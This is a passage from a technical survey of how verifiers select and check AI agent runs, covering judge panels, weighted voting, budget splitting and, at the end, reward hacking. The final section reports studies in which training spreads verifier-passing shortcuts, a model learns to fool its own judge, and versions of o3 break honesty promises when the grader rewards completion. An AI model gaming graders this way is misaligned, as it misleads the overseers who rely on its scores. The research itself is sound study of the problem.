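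It is less clear that hidden states are necessary. Most of the saving comes from having the yes/no model read fewer runs, which any filter that takes little compute would achieve. On DeepSWE-Preview's runs, LatentSift kept at least one correct run on 97.7% of the issues that had one, but keeping a random half would have done so on 93.2%. Han and colleagues also tried keeping the runs with the fewest steps. For R2E-Gym's larger agent, this gave a success rate of 47.6%, almost the same as LatentSift's. For DeepSWE-Preview, it did 1.7 points worse than LatentSift. Since LatentSift needs access to the model's internal states, a team might reasonably try filtering by step count first.

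### Checking a run claim by claim

These methods all select software patches, for which regression tests usually exist. Other tasks may have no tests, so the verifier has to work out what to check. Agent-as-a-Verifier, the system that found the eigenvalue bug, divides this work among several language models with different instructions. An ordinary program coordinates them and calculates the verdict, so no model can pass a run on its own.

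The system receives the task, the record of the run, the final answer and a copy of the files the agent left behind. It then proceeds as follows:

1. One model turns the run into a list of claims and notes which claims depend on others. It does this before any checks, so that their results cannot influence the list.
2. Another model derives the task's requirements from the task description and basic information about the starting files. It sees nothing of the run, so an agent cannot replace the real goal with an easier one, such as passing the tests it was given.
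3. A critic looks for ways to satisfy every requirement without doing the task, and for correct results that would break a requirement. The system revises the requirements in response.
4. For each requirement, one model proposes a check, another carries it out, and a third reviews whether the result really settles the question. A check might run a program, inspect a file or use a proof tool.
5. The coordinating program combines the results into one of five verdicts.

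From best to worst, the verdicts are:

- Verified: conclusive evidence shows that every requirement holds.
- Supported: every requirement holds, but some of the evidence is limited.
- Partial: some checks are impossible in the copied environment, and everything else holds.
- Unverified: a check did not finish, or all the evidence comes from the record of the run.
- Refuted: conclusive evidence shows that the result breaks a mandatory requirement.

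A verifier that marks a run "unverified" is abstaining. If the agent's log shows that it saved a file but nothing confirms that the file exists, the run cannot pass. A mistake in the agent's reasoning is not grounds for failing a run, because the verdict depends on whether the final result meets the task's requirements.

Sun and colleagues tested the system on five existing runs of each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. This version corrects the benchmark after *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found defects in 28 tasks. Sun and colleagues replayed each run's commands in the task's official environment to recover the run's final state. Choosing among the runs could change the result on only 36 tasks, because all five runs succeeded on 50 and all five failed on 3.

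| Verifier | Model | Credited mixed pools | Credited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | GPT-5.6 Luna | 24 of 36 | 74 of 89 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, best published result | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 28 of 36 | about 78 of 89 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 of 36 | 80 of 89 |
| Perfect selection | none | 36 of 36 | 86 of 89 |

Agent-as-a-Verifier's six-task lead over LLM-as-a-Verifier when both used GPT-5.6 Luna is less certain than it looks. LLM-as-a-Verifier works best with the probabilities a model assigns to different scores, which GPT-5.6 Luna does not provide. With a model that does provide them, LLM-as-a-Verifier came within about two tasks of Agent-as-a-Verifier.

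The more serious problem is how Sun and colleagues counted ties. They gave a verifier credit for a task if any top-ranked run was correct, even if wrong runs tied with it. Under this rule, a verifier that gave all five runs of every task the same verdict would get credit for all 36 mixed pools. LLM-as-a-Verifier should benefit much less, because its finer scores rarely tie.

Agent-as-a-Verifier's best@5 is therefore at most 30 of 36 on these pools, and Sun and colleagues don't report a figure with the ties broken. If 12 of the 30 credited pools were ties between one correct run and one wrong one, choosing at random would lose six of them on average, which would erase the lead over the same-model scorer. The number of ties also depends on how runs with the same verdict are separated, and the paper gives two rules for this. The rule in the main text favours the run that breaks fewer advisory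 requirements, while the one in the appendix favours the run with the larger share of requirements verified.

The six pools that the system missed show what can go wrong:

- In two pools, it verified a wrong run by checking it against the agent's own work. One agent had to recover a damaged database, for example, and the system compared the recovered contents with the database that the agent had repaired.
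- In two, it refuted the only correct run by reading a requirement too literally. One task named three software libraries, and the system rejected a run that also used `sys`, a standard part of Python.
- In two, it could not carry out the decisive checks. One of them needed an image model that the test environment could not run, so every run remained unverified.

A stronger model fixed some of these mistakes but not others. Sun and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra to rejudge a few pools with known errors. On a document-search task, Luna had verified a wrong answer because it matched the agent's own ranking of the documents. Terra did not accept the ranking as proof and judged the answer "partial". But Terra repeated the mistakes with the damaged database and `sys`, where the requirements themselves were wrong, so more careful checking did not help.

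### Correcting an agent while it works

Agent-as-a-Verifier can also check claims during a run. The agent submits them as it works, and when a check refutes one, the system returns the counterexample. In two of the three benchmarks that Sun and colleagues tried, the system also sent the agent back to work, up to three times, if it tried to finish without a passing verdict. The results measure pass@1:

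| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without the verifier | Solved with it | Solved only without it | Solved only with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 6 | 16 |
| CyberGym | 50 | 37 | 45 | 3 | 11 |

Across the three benchmarks, 30 tasks succeeded only with the verifier and 9 only without it. If the verifier made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about once in a thousand experiments, so the improvement is probably real.

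On one FrontierMath problem, the agent's first answer differed from the correct one by only about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for an ordinary numerical check to detect. The verifier showed by algebra that the answer was wrong, and the agent used this feedback to correct it. Without the verifier, the agent submitted the same wrong answer.

The verifier improved results but made runs take about ten times as long. Sun and colleagues did not compare it with an agent that spent the same time on further attempts or on checking its own work. Extra time is unlikely to explain all of the improvement on CyberGym, where both versions had the same limit of two hours per task, but an agent without the verifier may stop long before the limit.

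Checking finished runs was also slow in the selection experiment, taking tens of minutes per run compared with about three minutes for an ordinary agent run. By contrast, LLM-as-a-Verifier needed about five comparisons per task, each lasting a few seconds.

### Deciding which criteria need execution

A model can judge whether an email is polite by reading it, so that requirement doesn't justify a slower check. But a model cannot tell from a screenshot whether an application saved the right settings. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared program checks with a language model's judgement on 120 desktop tasks that people had also graded. Programs that read the applications' actual state agreed with the human verdict on 113 tasks, while a model that read the record and looked at screenshots agreed on 95.

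The two methods were much closer on individual requirements, with 97.3% agreement for the programs and 92.2% for the model. But small error rates add up when a task has several requirements. If a task has three and errors are independent, all three judgements are right 78% of the time at 92.2% accuracy each, and 92% of the time at 97.3%. Using a program to check even one or two of the requirements can therefore noticeably improve the overall verdict.

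Someone has to decide which requirements a program can check and which need a model's judgement. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether language models can make this decision. Suppose a company must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgement. A system that gives the materiality question to a program may approve every disclosure that merely mentions a conflict, while one that gives the date comparison to a model only wastes money.

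Rhodes split rules into 832 conditions and asked Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B to classify each one. The models almost always agreed on clear cases, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On conditions from the EU AI Act and guidance from FINRA, a US financial regulator, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50.

No model reliably avoided classifying conditions that needed judgement as checkable by a program. GPT-4o made this mistake for only 1% of such conditions in the regulations, but for 71% in the rules of a working credit agent, where a newer reasoning model made it for 92%. The exact rates are uncertain because only 24 of the agent's conditions needed judgement, but every model made the mistake more often with the agent's rules than with the regulations.

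A rule that names a specific data field can still be hard to check if the agent fills in that field itself. For example, one of the credit agent's rules forbids it to set `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. A program can easily read this field, but doing so would confirm only what the agent had recorded. Agent-as-a-Verifier had the same problem when it compared a recovered database with the agent's own repair.

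Asking several models does not solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. When all four called a condition from the regulations checkable, they were right 97% of the time, but only 83% for the agent's rules. Comparing a program's verdicts with those of another model is not much better. On the EU AI Act, Rhodes found 43 conditions for which a program always matched a reference model during calibration, and 79% of these were truly checkable. But for 16 of them, the reference model gave the same verdict in every case, so a program could match it without checking anything. Among the other 27, 67% were checkable, hardly more than the 62% among all conditions where the reference model's verdict varied.

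Rhodes therefore tests the check itself. The system uses a program only if it reads fields the agent cannot change, gives a different verdict when someone changes those fields, and gives the same verdict when someone merely rewords the record. Here are the results for the credit agent's 73 conditions:

| Method | Conditions given to a program | Wrongly given to a program | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
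| All four models agree | 41 | 7 | 83% |
| The program passes the tests | 20 | 3 | 85% |

The tests more than halved the number of wrong assignments, mainly by giving programs fewer conditions to check, which left a model to judge 53 conditions instead of 32. The share of correct assignments hardly changed.

A program can also pass these tests while checking only part of a requirement. One of the credit agent's obligations has three clauses, but the program written for it covered just one. Rhodes found no way to detect such an omission without asking a model to judge whether the program matches the rule.

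## What repeated checking buys and how to divide a budget

A second check of an agent's work is useful only if it can catch mistakes that the first one missed. In the earlier example of a verifier that accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones, the precision ceiling was 69% on a task that the agent solves 20% of the time. Suppose the verifier is a judge, and the system calls it three times per attempt and follows the majority. If the calls err independently, the majority accepts 97.2% of correct attempts and 2.8% of wrong ones, and the ceiling rises to 90%. If the second and third calls always repeat the first verdict, they add cost without raising the ceiling above 69%.

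### When more judge calls lower the ceiling

Real judges fall between these extremes, and extra calls can do harm. In Iyengar's analysis, each attempt has its own probability of being accepted on any one call. A judge almost never accepts an obvious mistake but may accept a subtle one on most calls. A majority vote over many calls accepts nearly every attempt whose probability is above one half and rejects nearly every attempt below it.

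Let T_k be the share of correct attempts that a majority of k calls accepts, and F_k the share of wrong ones. Using k calls instead of one lowers the ceiling if

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

In other words, the extra calls do harm if they multiply false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

Suppose an agent solves a task 40% of the time. For 60% of its wrong attempts, the judge accepts the attempt on 75% of calls, and for the rest it does so on 5% of calls. A single call then accepts 47% of the wrong attempts, and a long series accepts 60%. If the judge always accepts 90% of correct attempts and never accepts the other 10%, extra calls accept no more correct attempts, and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. If the judge instead accepts each correct attempt on 60% of calls, a long series accepts them all, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% despite the same increase in false acceptances.

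Iyengar tested this using the verdicts of eight language-model judges on 100 answers per question from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The questions came from MATH-500 and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Each call went to a randomly chosen judge.

| Nine calls compared with one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
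| Average precision ceiling | unchanged at 72% | from 57% to 64% |
| Success with 4 answers per question | almost unchanged | +1.2 points |
| Success with 16 answers | almost unchanged | +3.3 points |
| Success with 64 answers | almost unchanged | +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers, so a majority vote usually accepts those answers too. Checking nine times lowered the accuracy ceiling on 61% of the MATH-500 problems but raised it on 86% of the GPQA questions. The gain on GPQA grows with the number of answers, because the ceiling matters little until the system has enough attempts to approach it.

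Average error rates predict these gains poorly. When Iyengar used each judge pool's average rates over all GPQA questions, the forecast gains were 3.7, 7.3 and 10.0 points, two to three times the actual gains. Averaging leaves out how the judges' error rates vary with the difficulty of the question.

### Nine judges with about two independent votes

Choosing judges from different companies does not make their errors independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on a language task. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators chose. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is roughly

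effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. It was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth only 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. If their errors were independent, judges this accurate would almost never all agree on a wrong label.

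Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most annotators interpreted differently. But ambiguity probably isn't the whole explanation, because Kohli also found about two effective votes when the same panel chose the better of two responses to a prompt. Adding a different kind of check seems more promising than adding another language model, which is consistent with R2E-Gym's gain from combining tests with a model's score.

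### Voting on answers

Majority voting needs no judge, but it also fails when attempts share a mistake. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 30% of the time. In a large vote, the correct answer will almost certainly win if no wrong answer appears more than 20% of the time, and almost certainly lose if one appears 40% of the time. As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of voting therefore approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right.

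This explains why voting levelled off on Brown and colleagues' MATH samples while coverage rose to 98%. In Iyengar's analysis of those samples, voting accuracy stalled near 43% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On more than half of the problems, extra samples only make the vote more likely to choose a wrong answer.

Voting is still hard to beat on a small budget. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared it with a generative verifier that checks each answer several times and averages its verdicts. Earlier comparisons had given both methods the same number of answers, which ignores the cost of checking. If writing an answer costs 1 unit and checking it costs λ units, then S answers with V checks each cost

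C = S(1 + λV)

The trained verifier's checks were about twice as long as the answers, so λ was 2. Eight answers with 32 checks each therefore used as much compute as 520 unchecked answers.

The table shows how much more computation the verifier needed than voting did at its best:

| Model and problems | To match voting | To beat voting | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH, trained verifier | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
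| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH, trained verifier | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024, trained verifier | 16× | 256× | nearly double |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH, untrained verifier | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025, untrained verifier | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

The MATH tests used only 128 problems, so a gain of 3.8% is about five problems at most. The verifier helped most on hard problems, where a correct answer is more likely to be in the minority.

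### Weaver's weighted votes

If some verifiers are much better than others, a system can give them more weight. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built a method called Weaver that combines 33 reward models and language-model judges. Let t_i and f_i be the chances that verifier i accepts a correct answer and a wrong one. Weaver's weighting is equivalent to

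odds that an answer is correct = p/(1 − p) × r_1 × r_2 × … × r_m

where r_i is t_i/f_i if verifier i accepts the answer and (1 − t_i)/(1 − f_i) if it rejects it.

Suppose one verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, while three others each accept 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If the good verifier rejects an answer and the other three accept it, a majority vote accepts it by three to one. In the formula, each weak acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 1.5, and the rejection divides them by 9. Together, the four verdicts reduce the odds to three eighths of their original value.

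Weaver estimates these rates mostly without labels, in four steps:

1. It converts all the scores to the same scale and turns each into a yes or no. A few labeled questions, about 1% of the set, help to choose the pass mark and estimate p.
2. It drops verifiers that accept or reject nearly everything, with limits that depend on p.
3. It measures how often each pair of verifiers agrees. If their errors are independent, both accept an answer with probability p t_i t_j + (1 − p) f_i f_j. Weaver searches for the rates that best fit all the pairs.
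4. It uses these rates to score every answer and submits the one with the highest odds.

If several verifiers make the same mistakes, the method's third step can rate them as accurate because they agree, and the formula then counts each shared mistake several times.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues nevertheless report large gains with 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B:

| Benchmark | Single answer | Majority vote | Weaver | Pass@100 | Headroom recovered by Weaver |
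|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.0% | 83.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% | 75% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.9% | 47.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% | 77% |
| MMLU College | 82.6% | 84.1% | 94.9% | 96.0% | 92% |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9% | 74.4% | 90.2% | 92.0% | 92% |

An unweighted average of ten highly ranked reward models did little better than a single answer, at 69.1% against 68.4% across the four benchmarks. Kohli, by contrast, found that weighting judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even with access to the correct labels. The two results are compatible because Kohli's judges had similar error rates, between 28% and 36%, so there was little to gain from favoring the best, whereas the success rates of Weaver's verifiers differed by up to 37.5 points.

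The GPQA result is in doubt, however. Iyengar used the scores released with Weaver to choose the highest-scoring answer. On MATH-500, this achieved 86% to 93% success when choosing among 4 to 64 answers, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, it reached only about 43%, no better than a single unselected answer and worse than the 46% to 49% scored by a system using one judge call.

Iyengar doesn't explain the difference from the 72.1% in the original paper. One possible cause is how the scores were prepared. In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, Weaver's GPQA result fell to 52.0% both when they used a default pass mark of 0.5 and when they kept all the verifiers. But another comparison in their paper lists 72.4% for a pass mark of 0.5, so it is unclear how much the pass mark matters.

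The verifiers' scores also had an average correlation of only 0.02 to 0.04, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues present as useful diversity. Good verifiers' scores should be more correlated than that, because they all depend on whether the answer is correct. If half of the answers are correct, two verifiers that accept 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones have a correlation of 0.36 even when their errors are independent. The low correlation suggests that many of the 33 verifiers could barely distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

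Running all of Weaver's verifiers takes a lot of computation, so the team trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate their combined score. The smaller model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for checking by up to 99.97%. It needs separate training for each type of task, and it presumably reproduces Weaver's mistakes too.

### Splitting a budget between attempts and checks

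With a fixed budget, every extra check means fewer attempts. Singhi and colleagues tried up to 128 answers per problem and up to 128 checks per answer, and recorded the best combination for each budget C. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, they found

best number of answers ∝ C^0.57

best number of checks per answer ∝ C^0.39

A budget ten times as large should therefore buy about 3.7 times as many answers and 2.5 times as many checks of each one.

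Iyengar argues that no such rule suits every task and proposes running a labeled pilot instead. A team runs its agent on a sample of tasks, typically 8 to 64 times each, and records which attempts are correct and which ones the verifier accepts. A program uses these data to predict the success rate of every combination of models, attempts and checks that fits the budget, and picks the best. The next table shows how far several methods fell short of the best choice in hindsight, measured on new questions and averaged over budgets. A judge call used as much of the budget as an answer.

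| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Plan based on a pilot | 0.06 points | 0.02 points |
| Scaling rule above, adapted by Iyengar | 0.05 points | 1.20 points |
| Always one judge call per answer | 0.10 points | 2.58 points |
| Always nine judge calls per answer | 1.69 points | 3.84 points |

Nine calls did badly even on GPQA, where they improve the verdicts, because the system could afford far fewer answers.

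Other comparisons overstate the pilot's value. With a simulated verifier on MATH, the rule "always use the strongest model" lost about 12 points on average. But at the smallest budgets, even one sample from the 70-billion-parameter model exceeded the budget, so following the rule produced no answers. The planner drew three samples from an 8-billion-parameter model and solved 36% of the problems. Any sensible team would also switch to a smaller model in that situation, without needing a pilot.

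The best pass mark also depends on the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a pass mark of 0.5 cut the software agent's single-run success from 32.5% to 25.1%. The planner used no filter for a single run, a lenient pass mark for two, and a stricter one from four runs on. On average it fell 0.3 points short of the best choice in hindsight, compared with 2.6 points for a fixed mark of 0.5 and 3.6 for no filter. The planner had to estimate the verifier's error rates separately for easy and hard issues. When it used one average rate, it fell 2.4 points short, almost as much as the fixed mark.

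A pilot can lead to a good choice even when its forecasts are poor. In the simulated MATH test, the largest forecast error averaged 11 points, but the planner's choices lost only 0.5 points. Most of the error affected every option alike, so the ranking was still nearly right. But the pilot needs to resemble the system the team will deploy. When Iyengar took a small pilot from the oldest of 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified, the forecasts for the newer ones were much too low.

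### Choosing which tasks to try again

A system can also use a verifier that only accepts or rejects to decide when to stop, since attempts after the first acceptance don't improve the expected result. Iyengar simulated this on competition programming problems, using each problem's public tests as the verifier. Stopping at the first acceptance gave about the same success rate with 5% to 25% less computation. Using the saved computation on problems with no accepted program raised success by 0.56 points on average, which matched the best fixed plan chosen in hindsight.

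The next question is which of the remaining tasks deserve more attempts. If attempts are independent, one more attempt after k others raises the chance of solving a task by

p(1 − p)^k

which is the chance that the first k fail and the next succeeds. After nine attempts, this is 3.9% for a task with a solve rate of 10%, but only about 0.1% for a task with a solve rate of either 50% or 0.1%. The easier task almost certainly has a correct attempt already, and the harder one is nearly hopeless.

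Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, found at least 13 papers with rules that give the hardest tasks the most attempts. These rules work well when the model can solve most tasks within the budget. The best of them achieved at least half of the possible gain over dividing the budget equally on such benchmarks, but at most 13% on hard ones, even though Bae supplied the true solve rates.

A system that can check its attempts should drop solved tasks and keep working on the others. If it doesn't know which are easier, it can do no better than take them in turn. Bae also tested Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible solve rates for each task. Before each attempt, it draws a rate at random from each task's range and tries the task with the highest draw. Each failure shifts that task's range downwards. When the starting ranges came from a related model's past results on the same problems,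 the method solved 27% of the hardest set with an average of 16 attempts per problem. Taking the problems in turn solved 14%.

This approach suits benchmarks and training, where the same tasks recur. For new tasks, Bae tried to estimate difficulty from the text, a language model's rating, and a smaller model's attempts, but none added more than 1.7 points on the hardest sets.

The gain also nearly disappeared when the verifier accepted 5% of wrong attempts. If the agent solves a task only 2% of the time, about seven in ten accepted attempts are then wrong. The system would wrongly mark most of its hard tasks as solved and stop working on them.

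### Mixing models that fail on the same tasks

A team can also spend part of its budget on a second model. Iyengar proves that, with a perfect verifier, this raises coverage only if the second model is better than the first on the tasks that the first would still fail after using the whole budget. Average accuracy is therefore the wrong criterion for choosing the second model. Suppose model A solves one task 50% of the time and another never, so ten attempts at each task give about 50% coverage. Model B solves each task 20% of the time, which makes it less accurate than A on average, but five attempts from each model per task give 83% coverage. A model that solves the first task 60% of the time and never solves the second would add almost nothing, even though it is more accurate than A on average.

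In practice, models tend to fail on the same tasks. The solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on 128 MATH problems had a correlation of 0.80, and both models solved 38 of the problems less than 5% of the time. If their failures were independent, mixing the models would have raised coverage by about 5 points, but the actual gain was 1.6. Agents show the same pattern. All 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified failed on the same 26 of its 500 issues.

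### Stricter checks and missing proposals

No verifier can select a correct result that is missing from the pool. In *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*, Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested whether stricter checking helps an automated research system, fixing their main analysis in advance. The system searched for rules that schedule factory orders or decide how much of a vehicle's computing to send to roadside units. In each of 100 sessions per problem, the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B proposed 20 rules, and a program drew another 20 at random. Three verifiers of increasing strictness filtered the same proposals. The system then took the passing rule that did best on a training case and scored it once on a new case.

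As the checks became stricter, the language model's advantage over random proposals did not change significantly in scheduling and shrank from 0.10 to 0.06 on the scoring scale in the vehicle problem. The researchers had expected it to grow. In one session, the strictest verifier rejected a rule that would have scored 0.52 on the new case, and the replacement scored zero.

Advantage over random proposals is an odd measure of a verifier, because a better verifier could improve results equally for random proposals and the language model's. The selected rules also hardly improved. For the language model's proposals, the strictest verifier changed the average score by +0.10 in scheduling, where scores cover a much wider range, and by −0.02 in the vehicle problem.

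The two more lenient verifiers chose the same rule in 199 of 200 sessions. In scheduling, this was almost inevitable because a rule that broke the constraints got such a low training score that the system would not have chosen it even without the stricter check. In the vehicle problem, the verifiers were very similar. Of 310 test rules, the strictest verifier rejected 36.1% and the most lenient 34.8%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about verifiers that differ more in the errors they catch.

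In nearly half of the sessions, the best random rule beat the language model's best rule on the training case. Adding the random proposals to the model's own raised the average scheduling score by 1.52, about 15 times the effect of the strictest verifier, but did not help in the vehicle problem. Chen and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the results and attribute the improvement to a more varied pool. But the combined pool was also twice as large, and they did not test 40 proposals from the language model alone.

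## How agents learn to satisfy the verifier instead of the task

Most of the false acceptances described so far came from ordinary mistakes that a check happened to miss. An agent can also start producing such results more often because they pass. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score from a verifier without doing what the task intends, and it can come about in three ways:

- Selection keeps a lucky error. The agent was trying to do the task, the verifier missed its mistake, and the system submitted that run. The agent's next run is no more likely to contain the same mistake.
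- Training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts. If developers use the verdicts as rewards, the agent learns to repeat accepted runs, including the wrong ones.
- An agent at work notices the check and aims at it, even where passing the check conflicts with the task.

Best-of-N selection can do damage even when no model tries to deceive the verifier, because it favors whatever the verifier overrates. In one experiment from *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), selection did more damage than a model's attempt to persuade a judge. The model revised its code four times to raise the judge's score, which it saw after each revision. The score fell from 0.679 to 0.567, and the code's true quality fell too. A stronger model might have raised the score, and a training run provides far more chances to learn than four revisions.

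### How training makes a rare false pass common

Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train agents, repeats a simple cycle:

1. The agent makes several attempts at each training task.
2. The verifier scores them.
3. The training algorithm makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.
4. The updated agent makes new attempts, and the cycle starts again.

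The third step uses only the score, so it treats a false acceptance like a correct solution. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares each attempt with the average of its group. If one of eight attempts passes, its score of 1 is 0.875 above the average, while the other seven are each 0.125 below it. On a task that the agent can't yet solve, that single pass may be false, and training then reinforces only the behavior that produced it.

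Suppose an agent works honestly in 99% of its runs and takes a shortcut in the other 1%. Honest work passes 20% of the time and is then correct. The shortcut always passes and is always wrong. In a simplified form of training, the agent learns in each round to imitate the mix of runs that the verifier accepted in the previous one. The shortcut passes five times as often as honest work, so the odds of taking it grow fivefold per round:

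| Rounds of training | Runs that take the shortcut | Runs that pass | Runs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 20% |
| 1 | 5% | 24% | 19% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 16% |
| 3 | 56% | 65% | 9% |
| 4 | 86% | 89% | 3% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% | 1% |

A team that watched only the pass rate would see rapid progress. In real training, honest work would also improve, which would slow the shortcut's spread. Hard tasks are again the most exposed. If honest work passed 90% of the time, the shortcut would need 44 rounds instead of three to spread to more than half of the runs.

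A wrong result that passes no more often than honest work does not spread in this way. Suppose 20 out of every 100 honest runs pass and are correct, and one passes with a bug that the verifier can't see. Training makes both more common by the same factor. The agent may end up passing every time, but one pass in 21 will still be wrong.

### Weak tests and a persuadable judge

Ordinary gaps in a test suite seem to have the same effect as that hidden bug, at least in small models. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short programming tasks from MBPP. One version of the training rewarded programs for passing the original tests, about three per task. The other, otherwise identical, rewarded them for passing the roughly 100 extra tests from MBPP+ instead.

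In training, 2,821 programs earned a reward by passing the original tests but failed the extra tests, and an audit found genuine bugs in about 48% of them. The share of these false passes was near its final level within the first few steps and did not grow over 400 steps, or when Zhang doubled the length of training. On new tasks, the model trained with the stronger tests finished only 0.2 percentage points ahead of the one trained with the original tests. The untrained model already made the same errors, so training seems to have left existing mistakes in place without teaching the model to exploit the tests.

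Zhang warns against treating such errors as random noise. A weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, whereas randomly flipped verdicts average out over many attempts. Other researchers found that training tolerates random flips in up to 15% of verdicts with little loss. A third team built systematic false acceptances into arithmetic tasks and found that performance either plateaued at a lower level or, at worst, collapsed completely.

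With a language model as the verifier, training can go wrong much faster. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had the small model Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. An exact comparison with the answer key, which played no part in the training, showed what happened on 1,319 test problems:

| | Before training | After training |
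|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Answers that the judge accepts | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 65% | 91% |

The largest share of judge-approved answers that could be correct fell from about 28% to 21%, so by the end the judge's approval was almost no help in identifying correct answers. The judge's rewards caused this drop. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the answer key, accuracy rose by three points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy did not widen.

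The new errors also misled judges not used in the training. A Llama judge's false acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma judge's rose from 76% to 92%. Requiring Qwen, Llama and Gemma to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers.

Zhou's main experiment exaggerates the danger for models that are good at their task, because it stopped the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason, it was right 84% of the time, and the judge overestimated its accuracy by 9 points instead of 74. The overestimate cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so it must be small for a model that is nearly always right.

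The outcomes probably differed partly because a convincing style works on any problem, so training can reinforce it everywhere. Zhang's wrong programs shared no such trick, and all 55 programs in the largest group of errors were different.

Differences between verifiers also affect how much an agent learns. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter phone agent with four sources of reward and then tested it on AndroidWorld, a set of tasks in phone apps:

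| Source of reward | Accuracy of its verdicts | Success on easy tasks | Success on all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in program | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

As judges, GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 made fewer false acceptances. Of the runs it accepted, 93.7% were correct, compared with 80.2% for Qwen. This fits the idea that false acceptances do more harm in training than false rejections, but the evidence is thin. The table uses the best version from each training run, and with the final versions the two judges tied on the full set. The built-in program may also have an advantage, because the final test probably used the same program.

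### Later versions of o3 side with the grader

Working out what the grader rewards helps a model score well on every training task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this habit reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is difficult to observe because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

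The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents that put the grader in conflict with OpenAI's leadership. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while the leadership values honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. If the grader's supposed preference made no difference, both copies would break the promise equally often.

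They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run:

| Version of o3 | Promises broken, grader rewards completion | Promises broken, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version already broke the promise in nearly 87% of runs before it saw the documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore changed little, and the large difference arose because the model was more honest when it expected honesty to be rewarded. In 14 coding tests where the conflict concerned only programming style, later versions also sided more with the grader on average, though the trend varied between tests. None of these versions had received safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

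Højmark and colleagues also tested a copy of the open model gpt-oss-120b that someone else had trained to hack rewards. The grader's supposed preference shifted the copy's behavior by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. Learning to cheat on particular tests may make a model attend to graders in general.

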